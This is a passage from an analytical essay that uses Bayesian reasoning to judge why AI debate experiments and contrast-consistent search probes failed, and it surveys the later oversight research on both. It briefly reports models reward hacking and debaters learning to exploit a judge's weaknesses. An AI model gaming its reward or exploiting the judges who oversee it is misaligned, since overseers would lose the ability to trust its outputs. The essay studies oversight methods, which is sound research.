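| If h is true: two rounds are too few | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| If h is true: the judges did not need help | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| If h is true: the arguments or judges were not good enough | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The last four rows can add up to more than 1 because several faults can occur together.

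After the one-turn test, a supporter of debate could reasonably blame the lack of replies, as Parrish and colleagues did. But the two-turn test included replies, so that no longer explains both failures unless two rounds are also too few. The most probable explanation of both is now that the judges did not need help.

Strevens's and Dorling's methods give the same probabilities for h, because every surviving combination makes the failures certain. A reader who gave h a probability of 0.7 at the start would have ended at 0.55. One who started at 0.5 but was 90% sure that the judges needed help would have ended at 0.28.

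### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but got a different result. Their judges could see only the short quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal. The judges could also question the debaters and continue a debate for as long as they liked, although each extra round lowered their score. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

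The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the two groups were not perfectly matched, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the study. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers.

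Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got language models to debate more effectively by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. A tool marked genuine quotations so that debaters could not invent evidence.

| Experiment | Judges' access to the story | Debate | Consultancy | Neither |
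|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to five minutes | 72% | – | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quotations only | 76% | 54% | 48% |

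The "neither" column means different things for different studies. Parrish's judges still had the story and quotations from both sides, while Khan's had only the question and the two possible answers.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the hidden text was responsible for the gains. They used language models as debaters and judges on nine tasks, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. On the three tasks with a hidden article, judges did better with debate than when they answered alone without the article, but no better than when they could read it. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, nothing was hidden, and debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

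### Did the later successes support the original blame?

The evidence since 2022 counts against blaming the lack of replies for the failure. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns made little difference. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained one model for single-turn debates and another for two-turn debates, and judges were equally accurate with both.

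Arnesen's team also tested "double consultancy", in which two experts argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, much as Parrish's first writers did. On questions the team classed as hard, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. So most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides, and the chance to reply added 3.7 points on hard questions and 0.3 on easy ones.

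Blaming reading comprehension was also wrong as stated, because debate later worked on questions from the same collection. The best-fitting explanation is that Parrish's judges could look for the answer themselves. This was the most likely cause in the calculation above, and Michael and colleagues listed it as a possible reason for the different results.

Replacing this auxiliary was therefore a fairly good rescue, since it led to a successful new test. But the new test compared debate with a baseline that was easier to beat, a consultant who is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such a consultant is a poor adviser, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes further criticism of this baseline. Michael's four conditions did not include one in which judges saw both sides' quotations without arguments. Quotations alone had helped Parrish's judges, so debate may have worked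 in the later experiments mainly by giving judges evidence from the hidden story.

How much the later successes support h depends on how likely they were if h is false. Suppose debate had a 0.8 probability of beating consultancy if h is true. If it had a 0.6 probability even if h is false, because judges benefit from seeing both sides' evidence anyway, the success raises the probability of h only from 0.34 to 0.41. If it had a 0.1 probability, the success raises the probability of h to 0.81. Choosing between 0.6 and 0.1 requires comparing debate with showing judges the quotations alone.

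Khan and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for h. When they made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. We would expect this pattern if lies are harder to defend against an opponent. However, the most common cause of error in the debates was a weak argument from the honest side, usually with badly chosen quotations, so better debaters may have helped partly by choosing better quotations.

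### Debates with nothing hidden

If h is true in general, debate should also help a judge who has all the text but lacks the skill or knowledge to assess it. The results from 2026 are mixed.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a second model criticised or endorsed it. A weaker model that could see the whole task then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

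Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the pairings where debate didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a team could measure whether its critic and judge meet both conditions before relying on debate. A single critique gave almost the whole benefit, and further rounds of argument again added nothing.

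In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group started at 51% and stayed at about 50%. This is encouraging because the debaters did not have a hidden text to quote from. But the debate group started below 50%, so judges who lost confidence in their false beliefs and guessed would also have improved. Guessing would not have raised the consultancy group's accuracy. With language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant.

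Weak judges may also do better when advisers don't compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3 points better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse.

None of these experiments used debate to train models, which was its original purpose. Carro and colleagues report that two other teams did so in 2026. One found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The other improved accuracy in mathematics, but its debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

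Whether 0.34 was too low therefore has no simple answer. Debate clearly helps some judges in some settings, but the evidence for the broad 2018 claim does not justify near certainty. A reader who dropped the method after the 2022 experiments would have missed something useful, but adding replies did not immediately make it work.

### Finding truth by looking for consistency

The failure of contrast-consistent search (CCS) is easier to judge. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). An ordinary truth probe needs labelled examples, which people cannot supply for questions they cannot answer. CCS replaces the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

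For each yes-or-no question, the method creates a contrast pair. One text, x⁺, gives the answer "yes", and the other, x⁻, gives the answer "no". A language model processes both, and a probe turns its activations into two probabilities, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), that the text is true. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

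The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Two probabilities of 0.5 would satisfy that, so the second term is smaller when one of them is closer to 0. Before training, the method removes the average difference between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts, because otherwise the probe could get a perfect score by detecting which word came at the end.

Burns and colleagues found that CCS was on average somewhat more accurate than asking the model directly. The core hypothesis h for this case is their claim that truth has consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

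### A loss that any property can satisfy

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss does not favour truth. The proof is short. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal, and let g be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Now consider a probe that gives

p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g

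The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well. The probe therefore gets a perfect score for any g, even one unrelated to the right answer.

There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign "yes" and "no" to 20 questions, and all of them have zero loss, including the one that gets every answer right and the one that gets every answer wrong.

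The proof does not establish that a real probe will go wrong, because CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can find only properties that the model's activations represent linearly. Burns and colleagues could have been right that truth is nearly the only such property in practice. Farquhar's team tested this by training probes on questions with added distractions. In one experiment they put one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, into each prompt, and in another they included the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes tended to learn which word was present, or Alice's opinion, instead of the right answer.

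### Why blaming the distraction does not save the hypothesis

A defender of CCS might say the test was unfair because nobody would normally add random words to a prompt. The defender would then blame the failure on the false auxiliary assumption that the prompts contained no prominent distraction.

But h was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. If consistency picks out truth, an irrelevant word should fail the consistency test and so have no effect on the probe. The word can mislead the probe only because it passes the test. So a defender who blames the distraction has already accepted that h is false, and now defends only a weaker claim, h′, that CCS finds truth when truth is the most prominent feature available.

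Some real auxiliaries could still fail while h is true. The added words might have disrupted the model so badly that it no longer represented the answers, or the probe might have read an unsuitable layer. Let a be the assumption that nothing like this happened, with a prior of 0.9 because the changes to the prompts were small. Let h have a prior of 0.7 because the method had succeeded before. These priors and the likelihoods below illustrate what a reader might have thought just before the 2023 results.

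The result e is that the probe tracked the distraction. If h and a are both true, the likelihood of e is 0. If h is true and a is false, let it be 0.1, since most faults would reduce the probe to chance accuracy rather than make it detect an irrelevant word. If h is false, let it be 0.6, since the probe could then easily find a prominent distraction, though it might find something else.

| | h | a |
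|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Strevens: the refutation alone | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| All of e | 0.04 | 0.87 |

The refutation accounts for most of the drop in the probability of h, and the details of the failure account for the rest. If the likelihood given a false h were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the probability of h would end at 0.10. If the reader had given the test only an even chance of being sound, it would end at 0.16. Someone who had already lowered it to 0.3 after following the proof would end below 0.01. No reasonable choice of inputs leaves h probable, whereas in the debate case a few changes could put its probability on either side of one half.

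### From consistent pairs to coherent labels

Later researchers mostly accepted this diagnosis. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption in CCS. CCS removes the most prominent feature by subtracting the average difference between "yes" and "no" texts, then relies on truth being the next most prominent. The proposed repair sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which can also remove other distracting features. It aims to make h′ true more often but does not restore h.

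Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took the idea further in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that are logically consistent and predict one another. In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model first labels every question, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions. It then divides the questions into groups, trains the model on the labels of all groups but one, and uses the trained model to relabel the remaining group. After doing this for every group, it trains the model on the new labels and begins again.

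This is a much stronger requirement than the one in CCS, which checks each contrast pair separately. Random labels have zero loss under CCS but do badly under ICM, because the model cannot predict a random label from the others. But labels can meet this requirement without being true. If every question containing a particular word had the label "true", the model could learn that pattern and predict the labels perfectly.

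Wen's team showed a similar limit with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing made this the natural way for the model to rank poems, and ICM did no better than chance.

ICM works well on some ordinary tasks. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that it and several related methods have matched training on correct labels. The paper also proves that, for success, the pretrained model must already be a good approximation to the process that generates the data. Coherence therefore helps bring out answers to which the model already assigns high probability. The theorem does not establish whether a given model meets this condition on questions that people cannot check, which were the reason for avoiding labels.

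ICM's success is therefore some evidence for h′, and for the general hope of training models without labels. It is hardly any evidence for h, because ICM uses a different kind of consistency and still needs truth to be prominent. A more useful test would add Farquhar's distractions to ICM's data. If ICM still found the right answers, we would have more reason to credit coherence across questions.

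### Comparing the verdicts with later evidence

| | Debate | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|
| h before the failures | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| h after the failures | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Main suspect | h, or judges who did not need help | h |
| Later evidence | Debate helps when the text is hidden, and less reliably otherwise | Repairs and successors still depend on truth being prominent |

In both cases the calculation agrees fairly well with what researchers found later, but this does not show that the method is reliable.

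Anyone who assigns these probabilities today already knows how the research turned out, which can easily affect the numbers they choose. In the debate example, the assumption that judges needed help had a prior of 0.7. A reader in 2022 could have defended 0.9, since nobody can read 5,000 words in 90 seconds. With that prior, if h was true, the probability after both failures that the judges did not need help would have been only 0.26, and the probability that two rounds were too few would have been 0.52, so the calculation would have pointed to the wrong auxiliary. Only probabilities recorded in advance could rule out this kind of adjustment.

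The two cases are also not a random sample. Both methods were well known enough for other teams to keep working on them, and in each case the later work bears on the original explanation. Many failed methods get no such follow-up, so nobody learns whether the blame was fair. Debate is hard to judge because later experiments supported some versions of h and not others.

Even two clear successes would be weak evidence that a method assigns blame reliably. A method that blames the right assumption 80% of the time would get both cases right with probability 0.64, and one that is right 60% of the time would do so with probability 0.36. Two correct verdicts therefore favour the better method by less than 2 to 1, while sixteen out of twenty would favour it by about 6 to 1.
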